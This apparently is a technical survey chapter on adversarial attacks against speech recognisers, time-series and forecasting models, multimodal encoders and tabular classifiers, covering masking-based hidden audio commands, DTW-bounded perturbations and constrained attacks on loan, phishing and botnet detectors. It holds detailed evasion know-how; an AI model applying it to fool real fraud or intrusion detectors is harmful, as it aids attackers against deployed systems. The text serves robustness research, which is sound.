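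CTC is not ideal as an attack loss because the attacker can keep lowering it by making the model more certain of letters that already match the target. Carlini and Wagner therefore took the sequence their first attack found and applied a version of their margin loss to each frame, with a separate weight for each. This reduced the average change to −38 dB, or 1.3% of the loudest sample. But the improved examples were reliable only against a greedy decoder, which takes the most likely symbol in each frame. A decoder that compares whole phrases often produced a near match to the target instead of an exact one.

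### What listeners can't hear

Loudness alone doesn't determine whether a listener notices a change to a recording. A quiet change can be audible, especially during a pause in speech, and a louder one can go unnoticed if there is a strong sound at a nearby frequency, an effect known as masking. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr and colleagues, 2018) used the kind of hearing model behind MP3 compression to hide commands from listeners in sound sent to an older type of recogniser, which was only partly a neural network. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) used masking to attack Lingvo, a recogniser that is a neural network from end to end.

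Their method computes a masking threshold, the loudest sound that the recording would hide, for each moment and frequency:

1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, about an eighth of a second, and use a Fourier transform to measure the power at each frequency. Shift the decibel scale so that the loudest frequency in each window is at 96 dB.
2. Find the maskers. These are peaks in the spectrum that are loud enough to hear in silence and louder than anything else within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands, based on how the ear separates frequencies.
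3. Work out what each masker hides. The threshold is highest at the masker's own frequency and falls off on both sides, more slowly towards higher frequencies if the masker is loud.
4. Add up the power of all these thresholds and of the quietest audible sound at that frequency, then convert back to decibels.

For example, an 80 dB masker at 10 Bark (about 1,250 Hz) hides sounds of up to 71 dB at its own frequency, using Qin and colleagues' constants. It hides sounds of up to 44 dB one Bark lower and up to 59 dB one Bark higher.

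The perturbation set now contains every change that stays under the threshold $\theta_x(k)$ at each frequency $k$ in each window. With only one window, projection would just shrink the frequencies that were too loud. But the windows overlap, so a correction in one also changes its neighbours. Qin and colleagues used a penalty instead, the average amount by which the perturbation's power $\bar p_\delta(k)$ exceeds the threshold:

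$$\ell_\theta(x, \delta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \max\left(\bar p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\, 0\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of frequencies. Minimising this penalty from the start worked badly, because it is hard to push a large perturbation under the threshold while also fooling the network. The attack begins with 1,000 steps of ordinary PGD in a shrinking $\ell_\infty$ ball. It then removes the $\ell_\infty$ constraint and spends 4,000 steps minimising the recogniser's loss plus $\alpha \ell_\theta$, raising $\alpha$ when the attack succeeds and lowering it when the attack fails.

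All 1,000 examples produced the exact target sentence. In online listening tests, people reported background noise in 19% of clean recordings, 23% of the masked examples and 66% of examples made with the earlier method of Carlini and Wagner. The difference between 19% and 23% wasn't statistically significant. When listeners compared a masked example directly with its original, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The changes are therefore very hard to notice without the original, though not strictly inaudible.

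### Playback in a room

These attacks feed the altered file directly to the recogniser. If a loudspeaker plays it instead, the room adds echoes. Qin and colleagues simulated this by adding delayed and fainter copies of the sound to the recording, a linear operation that lets the gradient through. They didn't assume that the attacker knows the room, only the distribution $\mathcal{T}$ of likely rooms, and minimised the average loss:

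$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ L(f(r(x + \delta)), t) \right]$$

The function $r$ adds the echoes of one room, and each gradient step draws a new room. In simulated test rooms, neither the masked examples nor those of Carlini and Wagner ever produced the target sentence. Examples optimised over many rooms produced it 63% of the time, but every listener heard noise in them. Adding the masking penalty reduced the success rate to about 50%, and listeners still heard noise in 83% of the examples, compared with 6% of clean recordings.

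Qin and colleagues' attack didn't fully work with a real loudspeaker and microphone. Yakura and Sakuma's earlier attack did work when played aloud, but only for phrases of two or three words. Qin and colleagues mention that one of those earlier perturbations was louder than the original recording. They also point out that physical attacks on images had needed over 16 times as much distortion as digital ones, so the need for more distortion isn't limited to audio.

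Live speech adds another difficulty, because the attacker has to produce the perturbation before hearing the words it will cover. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) got round this by transcribing the first few seconds of speech and using a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how the sentence will continue. A small network then turns the sound and the predicted text into a three-second perturbation. They trained this network in advance with gradient steps on the CTC loss, so it needs only one pass during the attack, and the whole system takes about 0.6 seconds.

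The attack raised the word error rate of Wav2Vec 2.0, a widely used speech model, from 2.05% to 35.63%. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. The best earlier attack on live speech reached about a third of the new rate. Xie and colleagues required a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 20 dB, so the perturbation can have at most 1% of the energy of the speech it covers. They chose this limit because $\ell_p$ norms match hearing poorly, but it still defines an $\ell_2$ ball, with a radius of a tenth of the speech segment's own $\ell_2$ norm, and projection is a simple rescaling. The limit also doesn't account for masking.

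With no processing delay, the attack also did better than a PGD baseline that had access to the whole recording. This mainly suggests that the baseline was far from the best attack, because knowing the whole recording can't make the best possible perturbation worse. Xie and colleagues attribute the result to the predicted text.

An attacker can also prepare in advance by finding one perturbation that works on almost any recording. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Shen, 2025) studies attacks of this kind on OpenAI's Whisper, in which the attacker puts a short snippet of sound before the speech to stop the model from transcribing it. As with an image patch, the attacker can freely change a small region of the input and leaves the rest alone.

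### Dynamic time warping

Most attacks on time series, such as heart traces or movement-sensor readings, use methods developed for images. *GENADA* (2026) still lists FGSM and PGD among the standard baselines for time-series classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) describes it as an open challenge to design attacks that preserve smoothness and the dependence between time steps.

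The norms are a large part of the difficulty, because they compare each moment in one series with the same moment in the other. Take the series $X = (1, 3, 1, 0)$, which has a peak at the second step. In $Z = (1, 1, 3, 1)$ the same peak comes one step later, and $F = (1, 1, 1, 1)$ has no peak. The absolute differences add up to 5 between $X$ and $Z$ but only 3 between $X$ and $F$. The $\ell_2$ distances are 3 and 2.24, so the flat series is closer to $X$ than the delayed copy is by both measures.

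Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows one step to match several neighbouring steps in the other series. To find the cheapest matching, it fills in a table from the top left. Each entry is the cost $c_{ij}$ of matching step $i$ of $X$ to step $j$ of $Z$, plus the smallest of the entries diagonally before it, above it and to its left:

$$D_{ij} = c_{ij} + \min\left(D_{i-1,j-1},\, D_{i-1,j},\, D_{i,j-1}\right)$$

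The DTW distance is the number in the bottom right corner. With absolute differences as the cost, the table for $X$ and $Z$ is:

| | $Z_1 = 1$ | $Z_2 = 1$ | $Z_3 = 3$ | $Z_4 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = 1$ | **0** | **0** | 2 | 2 |
| $X_2 = 3$ | 2 | 2 | **0** | 2 |
| $X_3 = 1$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | **0** |
| $X_4 = 0$ | 3 | 3 | 5 | **1** |

The bold cells mark the alignment with the smallest total distance. It matches $X_1$ to the first two steps of $Z$, the peak of $X$ to the peak of $Z$, and the last two steps of $X$ to $Z_4$. The DTW distance is 1, while the distance between $X$ and the flat line is still 3.

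Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, used this distance to define the perturbation set. In the WISDM dataset, they found that some series from different classes were at most 2 apart in $\ell_2$ distance, yet PGD and FGSM needed an $\ell_2$ budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of series. With a budget that large, an attack can produce a series that actually belongs to another class.

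Belkhouja and colleagues also proved that, for the same limit, the DTW set contains the whole Euclidean ball and more. The ball is included because DTW considers the alignment that matches each step to its counterpart. The larger set provides more candidates to search, but the proof doesn't show that they keep their true label. Any series in the Euclidean ball that has changed class is also in the DTW set. The argument for DTW therefore depends on the data, and in their plots of one dataset, the classes separated better under DTW.

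Computing DTW at every gradient step is slow, because the table has $T^2$ entries for a series of length $T$, and the best alignment keeps changing. The attack instead picks a random alignment $P$ at the start and keeps it fixed. The cost along $P$, written $\mathrm{dist}_P$, takes time proportional to $T$ and is never less than the DTW distance, so keeping it small keeps the DTW distance small as well. Gradient descent then minimises

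$$\ell_{CW}(x') + \alpha_1\, \mathrm{dist}_P(x, x') - \alpha_2\, \mathrm{dist}_{\mathrm{diag}}(x, x')$$

where $\ell_{CW}$ is the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner. The last term, the cost of matching every step to its own counterpart, pushes the result away from examples that a Euclidean attack would find. As in the masking attack, penalties replace the projection.

On five datasets, the attack made a convolutional network with known parameters assign the chosen label to every input. Different alignments usually produced different adversarial examples, which is useful for adversarial training. Belkhouja and colleagues excluded alignments that matched many steps of one series to only a few of the other, because the resulting examples no longer looked like the original. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) has since used dynamic time warping (DTW) to certify anomaly detection models, proving that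 no permitted change to an input alters the prediction.

### One perturbation for speech and radio emissions

Coda and colleagues designed a single perturbation to add to any signal of a given type. They tested the method on one-second recordings of ten spoken commands and on voltage measurements of the unintended radio emissions from 20 household devices, such as a fan and an alarm clock. In both cases the model turned the signal into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and gave it to an image classifier.

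The attack takes its gradient steps on the Fourier coefficients of $v$, which describe how strong each frequency is and where its wave starts. An inverse Fourier transform turns them back into a waveform before each pass through the model. This change of coordinates makes it easy to add two requirements:

- The perturbation should work at any starting time, so that an attacker can play it on a loop. Delaying a signal by $t$ multiplies its coefficient for frequency $k$ by $e^{i 2\pi k t / T}$ (up to the sign convention), and the attack applies a random delay of this kind at every training step.
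- It should use only frequencies that the original signal contains, so that a filter can't remove it. A penalty applies whenever a coefficient of $x + v$ is more than twice as large as that of $x$.

Both requirements had the intended effect. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the perturbation changed 30–37% of the correct predictions on speech, whatever the delay. A version trained without random delays changed 35% with no delay and less than 15% with a delay. When a defender removed high frequencies, the attack had a success rate of at least 32% on speech, while the success rates of FGSM and an earlier universal attack fell from 40% to below 20% at the strongest filter settings. On the radio data, the attack's success rate averaged 82% across all filters.

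The attack is much weaker than one computed separately for each input, and it needs more noise. A ratio of 10 dB allows ten times as much noise energy as the 20 dB limit of Xie and colleagues. The attack also transferred poorly to a DeepSpeech recogniser. When Coda and colleagues added the perturbation to recordings at 5 dB, its success rate was 51%, compared with 48% for random noise of the same energy.

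### Forecasting models

A forecasting model outputs a series of numbers, so an attacker can use the forecasting error as the loss. The true future values aren't available at the time of the attack, so *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own unattacked forecast instead. A targeted attack minimises the distance between the model's output and a forecast the attacker has designed, such as the original forecast turned upside down or with a steady drift added.

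They tested six foundation models, which are trained on many kinds of series and then forecast new ones without further training. Their perturbation set limits both the share $r$ of time steps that the attacker may change and the size $\epsilon$ of each change. Choosing the best steps would require a discrete search, but the steps just before the forecast turned out to matter most, so the attack changes only those. Projection then clips each change to at most $\epsilon$ and resets all other steps to their original values.

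The table shows the increase in error divided by the error without an attack, so 1 means the error doubled. Each range covers eight datasets. SimBA is a black-box attack that tries preset changes one at a time and keeps those that help the attack.

| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
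| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | not run | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | not run | 0.52 to 2.50 |

PGD greatly degraded TimesFM but seemed weak against TimeMoE, where SimBA did better on all eight datasets. SimBA is a black-box attack and uses less information than PGD, so this result suggests that TimeMoE blocks the gradient rather than that it is robust. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is the mechanism that sends each input to a few specialised parts of the model. Chronos and TabPFN-TS also block the gradient, because they convert their inputs to discrete values. A straight-through estimator, as used on image tokenizers, would be a stronger test for both. UniTS held up fairly well against both PGD and SimBA.

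The budgets were large: the figures average over values of $\epsilon$ from 0.25 to 1, multiplied by the variance of the series. For a series with variance 1, the largest budget lets the attacker move a value by a full standard deviation, which someone watching the data might well notice. When the attacker could change half the steps, lengthening the input from 128 to 512 steps raised the forecasting error more than sevenfold. This fits the linear argument that many small changes add up, since the attacker controlled four times as many values in the longer input.

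### One attack on six data types

Some models take several types of input. An attack on a video with sound can use one loss, give the frames and the audio each their own budget, and project the two perturbations separately. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) used this method with a single FGSM step in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* and reached a success rate of up to 78.3%. The same examples fooled seven other audio-visual models 31.7% of the time on average.

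Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack on six types of input in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*. They studied models that turn each type into an embedding in one shared space and choose the class whose reference embedding points in the most similar direction. The attack was AutoAttack, a standard set of four methods that includes two versions of APGD, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of up to 8/255. For thermal images, which had only two classes, they used just two of the four methods.

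They also tested a defence they call calibration. It leaves the original encoder unchanged and adds a small network after it. This network first learns to reproduce the encoder's embeddings and then trains on attacked inputs. UniBind is the only one of their three models that accepts all six types, and the table gives its percentage accuracy before and after the version of calibration trained with cross-entropy.

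| Input (dataset) | Original, no attack | Original, 2/255 | Original, 8/255 | Calibrated, no attack | Calibrated, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image (ImageNet) | 82.9 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 63.8 | 4.7 |
| Video (MSR-VTT) | 34.7 | 17.0 | 13.7 | 62.9 | 61.5 |
| Video (UCF-101) | 74.3 | 20.3 | 12.5 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Event camera (N-ImageNet) | 12.7 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 14.1 | 10.8 |
| Point cloud (ModelNet40) | 71.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.0 | 61.5 |
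| Thermal (LLVIP) | 72.9 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 74.5 | 98.6 |
| Audio (ESC-50) | 70.6 | 7.7 | 1.5 | 40.1 | 48.3 |

An event camera records changes in brightness instead of whole frames, and a point cloud is a list of positions in space. The original model failed on nearly everything at a perturbation size of 8/255. Liao and colleagues conclude that non-visual inputs are especially vulnerable, but their results show this clearly only for point clouds, since accuracy fell even lower on ordinary images than on audio. Video appears more robust here, but LanguageBind, another of the three models, scored zero on both video datasets at 4/255. The same perturbation size also does not represent the same difficulty for a pixel as for a position in space.

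The calibration results are harder to believe because accuracy was higher under attack than without an attack for point clouds, thermal images and audio. An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so the strongest attack can't raise accuracy. On thermal images, accuracy under attack even rose with the budget, from 93.0% at 2/255 to 98.6% at 8/255, although the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does.

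A likely explanation is that the added network learned to recognise traces of the attack. Liao and colleagues generated the training attacks in advance and don't say whether they ran new ones against the calibrated model. With only two thermal classes, a successful attack always pushes the embedding towards the other class, a shift the network could learn to reverse. On MSR-VTT, accuracy without an attack nearly doubled, which suggests that part of the gain there came from training on labelled task examples. Measuring the defence properly would require attacks that use gradients through the encoder and the added network together, which should be straightforward to compute because both are differentiable.

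## Tabular data with mixed types and constraints

An attacker can run PGD on a table row because it is a list of numbers, but the conditions that make PGD work on pixels and sound samples hold for only some columns. Pixels all measure brightness on one scale, and each can change independently. In a table, one column may be in dollars and another in years, while others may hold categories, facts the attacker can't control, or values computed from other columns.

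### One PGD step on a loan application

Suppose that a lender's model rejects an application for 10,000 dollars over 36 months at 1% interest a month. The row has four columns: the loan amount, the applicant's housing (rent, mortgage or own), the number of past bankruptcies and the monthly instalment. The applicant can't change the bankruptcies. The instalment $I$ follows from the amount $L$, the monthly rate $R$ and the number of months $T$:

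$$I = \frac{L R (1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

Here the formula gives 332.14 dollars. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) lists this formula among the constraints on a public dataset of loans from the company Lending Club.

The model rescales each numeric column to run from 0 to 1. Suppose that the maximum is 40,000 dollars for the amount, 10 for the bankruptcies and 1,600 dollars for the instalment. An $\ell_\infty$ step of 0.05 towards approval might then have this effect:

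| Column | Original value | Scaled | After the step | What it now means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 10,000 dollars | 0.25 | 0.20 | 8,000 dollars |
| Housing | rent | (1, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0.05, 0.05) | no category |
| Bankruptcies | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | half a bankruptcy |
| Instalment | 332.14 dollars | 0.208 | 0.158 | 252.14 dollars |

Only the new amount makes sense on its own, and it doesn't match the new instalment, because the monthly instalment on a loan of 8,000 dollars is 265.71 dollars. The model may well approve this row, but nobody could submit it. Rounding the housing column to its largest entry gives "rent" again. With any $\ell_\infty$ budget below 0.5, the original category keeps the largest entry, so PGD with rounding can't change a category.

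### A budget for each column

The same step of 0.05 changed one column by 2,000 dollars and another, a count of bankruptcies, by 0.5. A weighted norm avoids this mismatch by limiting $\lVert W\delta \rVert_2$ instead of $\lVert \delta \rVert_2$, where the matrix $W$ sets how much each change counts toward the limit. A large weight keeps a column nearly fixed, and a mask that sets the column's gradient to zero keeps it completely fixed.

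$W$ can also account for correlated columns. Suppose the amount and the instalment have a correlation of 0.95 and are both measured in standard deviations. Lowering both by 1 has an ordinary $\ell_2$ length of 1.41, and so does lowering one by 1 and raising the other by 1. If $W$ comes from the covariance of the two columns, the lengths become 1.01 and 6.32, so the unlikely combination uses far more of the budget.

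*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) built perturbation sets from covariances and from Shapley values, which estimate how much each column contributes to a prediction. Training on these sets made models more robust in three applications. However, a weighted norm only penalizes an instalment that is inconsistent with the other columns, and doesn't rule it out.

### Penalties, repairs and evolutionary search

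The perturbation set has to include the constraints to rule out impossible rows. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) writes each constraint as $g_j(x) \le b_j$ and looks for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that produces a wrong label while the changed row still satisfies every constraint. Projection onto such a set can be very hard because the constraints can be non-linear and link many columns.

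Constrained PGD (C-PGD), the gradient attack of Simonetto and colleagues, puts the constraints into the loss instead:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon} \; L(f(x+\delta), y) - \sum_i \mathrm{penalty}_i(x+\delta)$$

Each penalty is zero when the row satisfies the constraint and grows with the violation. For $a \le b$ it is $\max(0, a-b)$, and for $a = b$ it is $|a-b|$. The combined penalty for two conditions is the sum of their penalties if both must hold, or the smaller of the two if either is enough. The mismatched instalment above has a penalty of 13.57 dollars, or about 0.008 on the scaled column.

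C-PGD uses gradients only for the convex penalties and handles the others with a repair function after each step. In the loan example, the repair would recompute the instalment as 265.71 dollars. With the bankruptcies frozen and the housing rounded to "rent", the row is now valid. But the repair has also undone part of the change that PGD made to get the application approved, so the model may still reject it.

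Simonetto and colleagues also built an evolutionary search, MoEvA2 (MOEVA in later papers), which needs only the model's output scores. It starts with many copies of the original row. In each generation it combines pairs of rows, randomly alters columns that the attacker controls, and keeps the rows that do best on the model's score, the distance from the original and the total penalty.

They tested these attacks on two neural networks. One used 47 columns, with ten relationships between them, to predict whether Lending Club borrowers would repay. The other used 756 columns, with 360 relationships, to detect traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The table gives percentages of the original rows.

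| Data | Attack | Satisfied the constraints | Got a wrong label | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 0 | 22.20 | 0 |
| | PGD, then a constraint solver | 2.43 | 0 | 0 |
| | C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| | MoEvA2 | 100 | 99.90 | 97.48 |
| Botnet | PGD | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| | PGD, then a constraint solver | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | C-PGD | 0 | 17.57 | 0 |
| | MoEvA2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the botnet data, PGD fooled the network every time but never produced a valid row. A solver that looked for valid rows near PGD's results found them, but the network classified them all correctly. C-PGD failed there too, and Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to hundreds of penalties whose gradients point in different directions.

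The large gap between C-PGD and MoEvA2 on the loans suggested that the gradient attack was weak. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) improved it to CAPGD, which halves its step size when the loss stops rising, adds momentum, starts from both the original row and a random one, and after each step recomputes the columns defined by formulas. Their constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then runs the MOEVA search only on the rows where CAPGD fails.

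The table shows selected accuracies, in percent, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. An invalid row counts as a failed attack. The attacks started only from rows of the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or rejected loans. RLN, STG, TabNet and TabTransformer are neural networks designed for tables.

| Data | Model | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
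| Loans | RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Loans | STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Phishing | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| Intensive care | TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| Botnet | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Botnet | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

Gradients therefore work much better on constrained tables than C-PGD's results had suggested. CAPGD was also faster, taking under ten seconds per run, while MOEVA took between 48 and 165 seconds. But CAPGD failed completely on the botnet data. On the same data, some networks seemed robust to the evolutionary search only because it was too short. RLN's accuracy was 94.0% after 100 generations, below 40% after 200 and zero after 1,000. TabTransformer and STG remained robust even under the longest search.

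Constraints can also make a defence look better than it is. In their 2021 paper, Simonetto and colleagues added columns to the data, each of which records whether exactly one of two existing columns is at or above its average. An attacker who changes the original columns must keep the new ones consistent. The added constraints cut MoEvA2's success rate from 97.48% to 80.43% on the loan data and from 100% to zero on the botnet data. However, the new columns contain no new information, and an attacker could recompute them after each change. Attackers can still submit the same applications or traffic flows as before, so at least part of the gain may come from making the search harder rather than the model more robust.

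### Budgets measured in money

All these attacks limit the distance between the original input and the altered one, which for images stands in for how visible the change is. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that this makes little sense for a task like fraud detection. It isn't clear whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is "imperceptible", and a fraudster trying to get a large transaction past the detector cares about the price of the second phone rather than how noticeable the switch is.

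They therefore replace the distance with a cost $c(x, x')$, which can be in dollars and can differ between raising and lowering the same column. A cost-bounded attacker has a fixed amount to spend. A utility-bounded attacker requires the gain from an attack, minus its cost, to be at least some margin $\tau$. If changing the row doesn't change the gain $g(x)$, each row simply has its own budget:

$$c(x, x') \le g(x) - \tau$$

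A fraudster who only needs to break even could spend up to 2,000 dollars on a transaction worth 2,000, but only 200 on one worth 200. A defence that assumes the same attack budget for every transaction can therefore protect small ones too much and large ones too little.

Kireev and colleagues don't require the true label to stay the same when an attacker changes the input. This suits fraud detection, because a fraudulent payment is still fraudulent when it comes from a different phone. It suits lending less well, because an applicant who asks for 8,000 dollars instead of 10,000 may really be a better risk, and the model would then be right to approve the loan. A cost budget limits the changes to those an attacker can afford, but somebody still has to decide which of them count as cheating.

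One attack on tabular data changes one column at a time, choosing the change that raises the model's score most per unit of cost. For example, it prefers a change that costs 2 dollars and raises the score by 0.02 to one that costs 10 dollars and raises it by 0.05. Numeric columns take values from a grid. On a set of about 600,000 financial transactions, keeping the best 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of one gave the same success rate, to the nearest percentage point. The search is too slow for adversarial training, which was instead done with PGD on a relaxation of the categories with a cost-weighted $\ell_1$ budget.

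### Success and imperceptibility

Where a clerk or an analyst reviews the rows, an attacker has a reason to avoid conspicuous changes. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well attacks designed for images avoid such changes. It tested FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, BIM, which is PGD without the random start, and DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the model as linear and moves to the nearest boundary between labels. The attacks were run on eleven datasets, three with categorical columns, against logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and two transformers, with random noise as a control.

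Four measures describe how noticeable a change is: its $\ell_2$ length, the share of columns changed, the share of rows that became statistical outliers, and the size of the changes relative to each column's usual spread. DeepFool gave the best balance of high success and small changes. The Carlini–Wagner results fell into two groups. Both were hard to notice, but only one was successful. FGSM, BIM and PGD usually succeeded but made obvious changes. On Adult, a census dataset, nearly all the rows they produced were outliers, compared with 14–34% for Carlini–Wagner and 20–46% for DeepFool.

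Part of this trade-off comes from how the attacks use their budget. In this comparison, FGSM, BIM and PGD had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, or 30% of each column's range. FGSM uses all of it even on rows where a much smaller change would work, while DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner look for the smallest change that works. A fairer test would shrink each successful $\ell_\infty$ change until it only just succeeded.

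The combined score is also flawed because it is a harmonic mean of the four measures, which depends mostly on the smallest values. Lower values mean harder to notice, so one very good measure can outweigh three bad ones. For example, scores of 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.01 have a harmonic mean of about 0.04.

These attacks do little with categories. Against the three neural networks, FGSM and BIM changed almost none of the one-hot entries on Adult. He and colleagues describe this as a preference for numeric columns, but FGSM moves every entry that has a non-zero gradient, apart from those that clipping puts back, so the gradient probably never reached the categories. PGD changed about half of the entries, which He and colleagues attribute to its projection. Its random start is a simpler explanation, because it shifts every entry and clipping to the range from 0 to 1 then undoes about half of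 the shifts. Within a budget of 0.3, rounding would restore the original category anyway.

Some of the reported distances are too large for that budget. Across Adult's 105 columns, an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.3 can have an $\ell_2$ length of at most 3.07, but the benchmark reports 4.42 for PGD on the ordinary network. None of the measures depends on whether the altered row satisfies the constraints, so a high success rate is not evidence that an attacker could use the altered rows.

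### Tree ensembles

Many systems for tabular data use decision trees rather than neural networks. A tree compares one column at a time with a threshold, for example by checking whether the loan is above 9,000 dollars. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees. Boosting, which the XGBoost library implements, trains each tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones and adds up their outputs. The output of all these models stays constant until a column crosses a threshold and then jumps, so trees, like rounding, provide no useful gradient.

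An attacker can search for adversarial examples instead of using gradients. The greedy search of Kireev and colleagues works on boosted trees because it uses only the model's scores. MoEvA2 found valid adversarial examples for 41.51% of loans on a random forest, 39.30% of malware files, 31.89% of phishing addresses and 5.41% of botnet rows.

An attacker can also use transfer, running a gradient attack on a neural network trained for the same task and submitting the resulting rows to the trees. Because the constraints apply to the row, a row that is valid for one model is valid for the other. Transfer may fail if the two models rely on different columns. The best measurements of how often it works come from research on a newer kind of model.

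### Models that read labelled rows

A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN or TabICL, is a transformer trained on many synthetic tables. It classifies new rows without further training by taking them as input together with a context of labelled rows from the same task. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked the test rows and left the context unchanged. They used three of the datasets from the 2024 paper and the same $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

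| Model | Loans: no attack | Loans: CAA | Phishing: no attack | Phishing: CAA | Intensive care: no attack | Intensive care: CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 9.0 | 97.1 | 25.2 | 70.7 | 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 10.2 | 96.7 | 20.2 | 75.5 | 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | 97.4 | 16.3 | 80.4 | 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 95.9 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 | 52.6 | 93.3 | 56.9 | 77.6 | 63.6 |

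Djilani and colleagues conclude that foundation models are more vulnerable than the best specialised models. Both foundation models are indeed more vulnerable than STG, but only about as vulnerable as XGBoost. On phishing, CAPGD alone left TabICL with 82.9% accuracy, while CAA reduced it to 20.2%, so a gradient-only test would have made the model look robust. The CAA scores are also upper bounds on robust accuracy, since extending the search from 50 to 200 generations more than halved both foundation models' accuracy on phishing.

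They also tested the rows made for one model on the others. The next table gives the tree models' accuracy on rows from different sources. "Best network" is the most damaging of five specialised neural networks, though an attacker wouldn't know in advance which one that is.

| Data | Target | From TabPFNv2 | From TabICL | From best network | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Random forest | 30.8 | 34.8 | 6.5 | 27.5 |
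| | XGBoost | 32.7 | 36.8 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Phishing | Random forest | 82.2 | 86.5 | 76.3 | 48.3 |
| | XGBoost | 53.1 | 61.3 | 46.6 | 16.3 |
| Intensive care | Random forest | 29.0 | 27.7 | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| | XGBoost | 57.3 | 56.7 | 60.8 | 35.7 |

On the loans, attacks transferred from a neural network lowered the random forest's accuracy far more than a direct search did, so its 27.5% accuracy under direct attack overstated its robustness. On phishing, transferred attacks were much weaker than the direct search. Foundation models were usually not the best source of transferred attacks, but they are convenient because the attacker needs only labelled rows and no training. Attacks made on one copy of TabPFNv2 also worked less well on another copy with a different context. On the loans, the target's accuracy fell to 9.2% when both copies had the same context, but only to 46.0% when the attacker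 had a tenth of the context rows.

Because predictions depend on the context, a defender can change the context instead of the model's weights. Adversarial in-context learning, a method from Djilani and colleagues, splits the context into five parts. It attacks the rows in one part while the model uses the others as context, puts the altered rows back with their correct labels, and moves on to the next part. It makes up to 20 passes, always starting from the original rows so that the changes don't accumulate beyond a budget of 0.3.

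When CAA generated the altered context rows, TabPFNv2's accuracy under CAA rose from 9.0% to 41.2% on loans, from 25.2% to 69.4% on phishing and from 30.8% to 51.5% on intensive care. Fine-tuning the weights with the same attack reached only 12.0%, 31.2% and 31.1%. When CAPGD, a gradient attack, generated the phishing rows instead, accuracy was 94.7% against CAPGD but only 25.9% against CAA, which also uses a search. That was barely above the original 25.2%.

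All these accuracies cover a single class, so a model could raise them just by predicting that class more often. Djilani and colleagues' results on the full, unattacked test sets mostly rule this out for TabPFNv2. On loans, for example, the share of its positive predictions that were correct changed only from 33.9% to 33.4%. The best specialised networks still did better after ordinary adversarial training, with TabTransformer reaching 69.9% on loans and STG reaching 89.8% on phishing. But the same training lowered STG's accuracy on loans to 16.7% even without an attack.

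Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested the newer TabPFN-2.5 alongside TabICL and XGBoost on two network traffic datasets. They trained a small neural network to imitate each model's output probabilities, ran PGD on that network and submitted the perturbed inputs to the original model. As a control, they added random noise with the same $\ell_\infty$ budget. On one dataset, the share of rows whose predictions changed was 54 percentage points higher with PGD than with noise for TabPFN-2.5, and 52 points higher for XGBoost, each at its most favourable budget.

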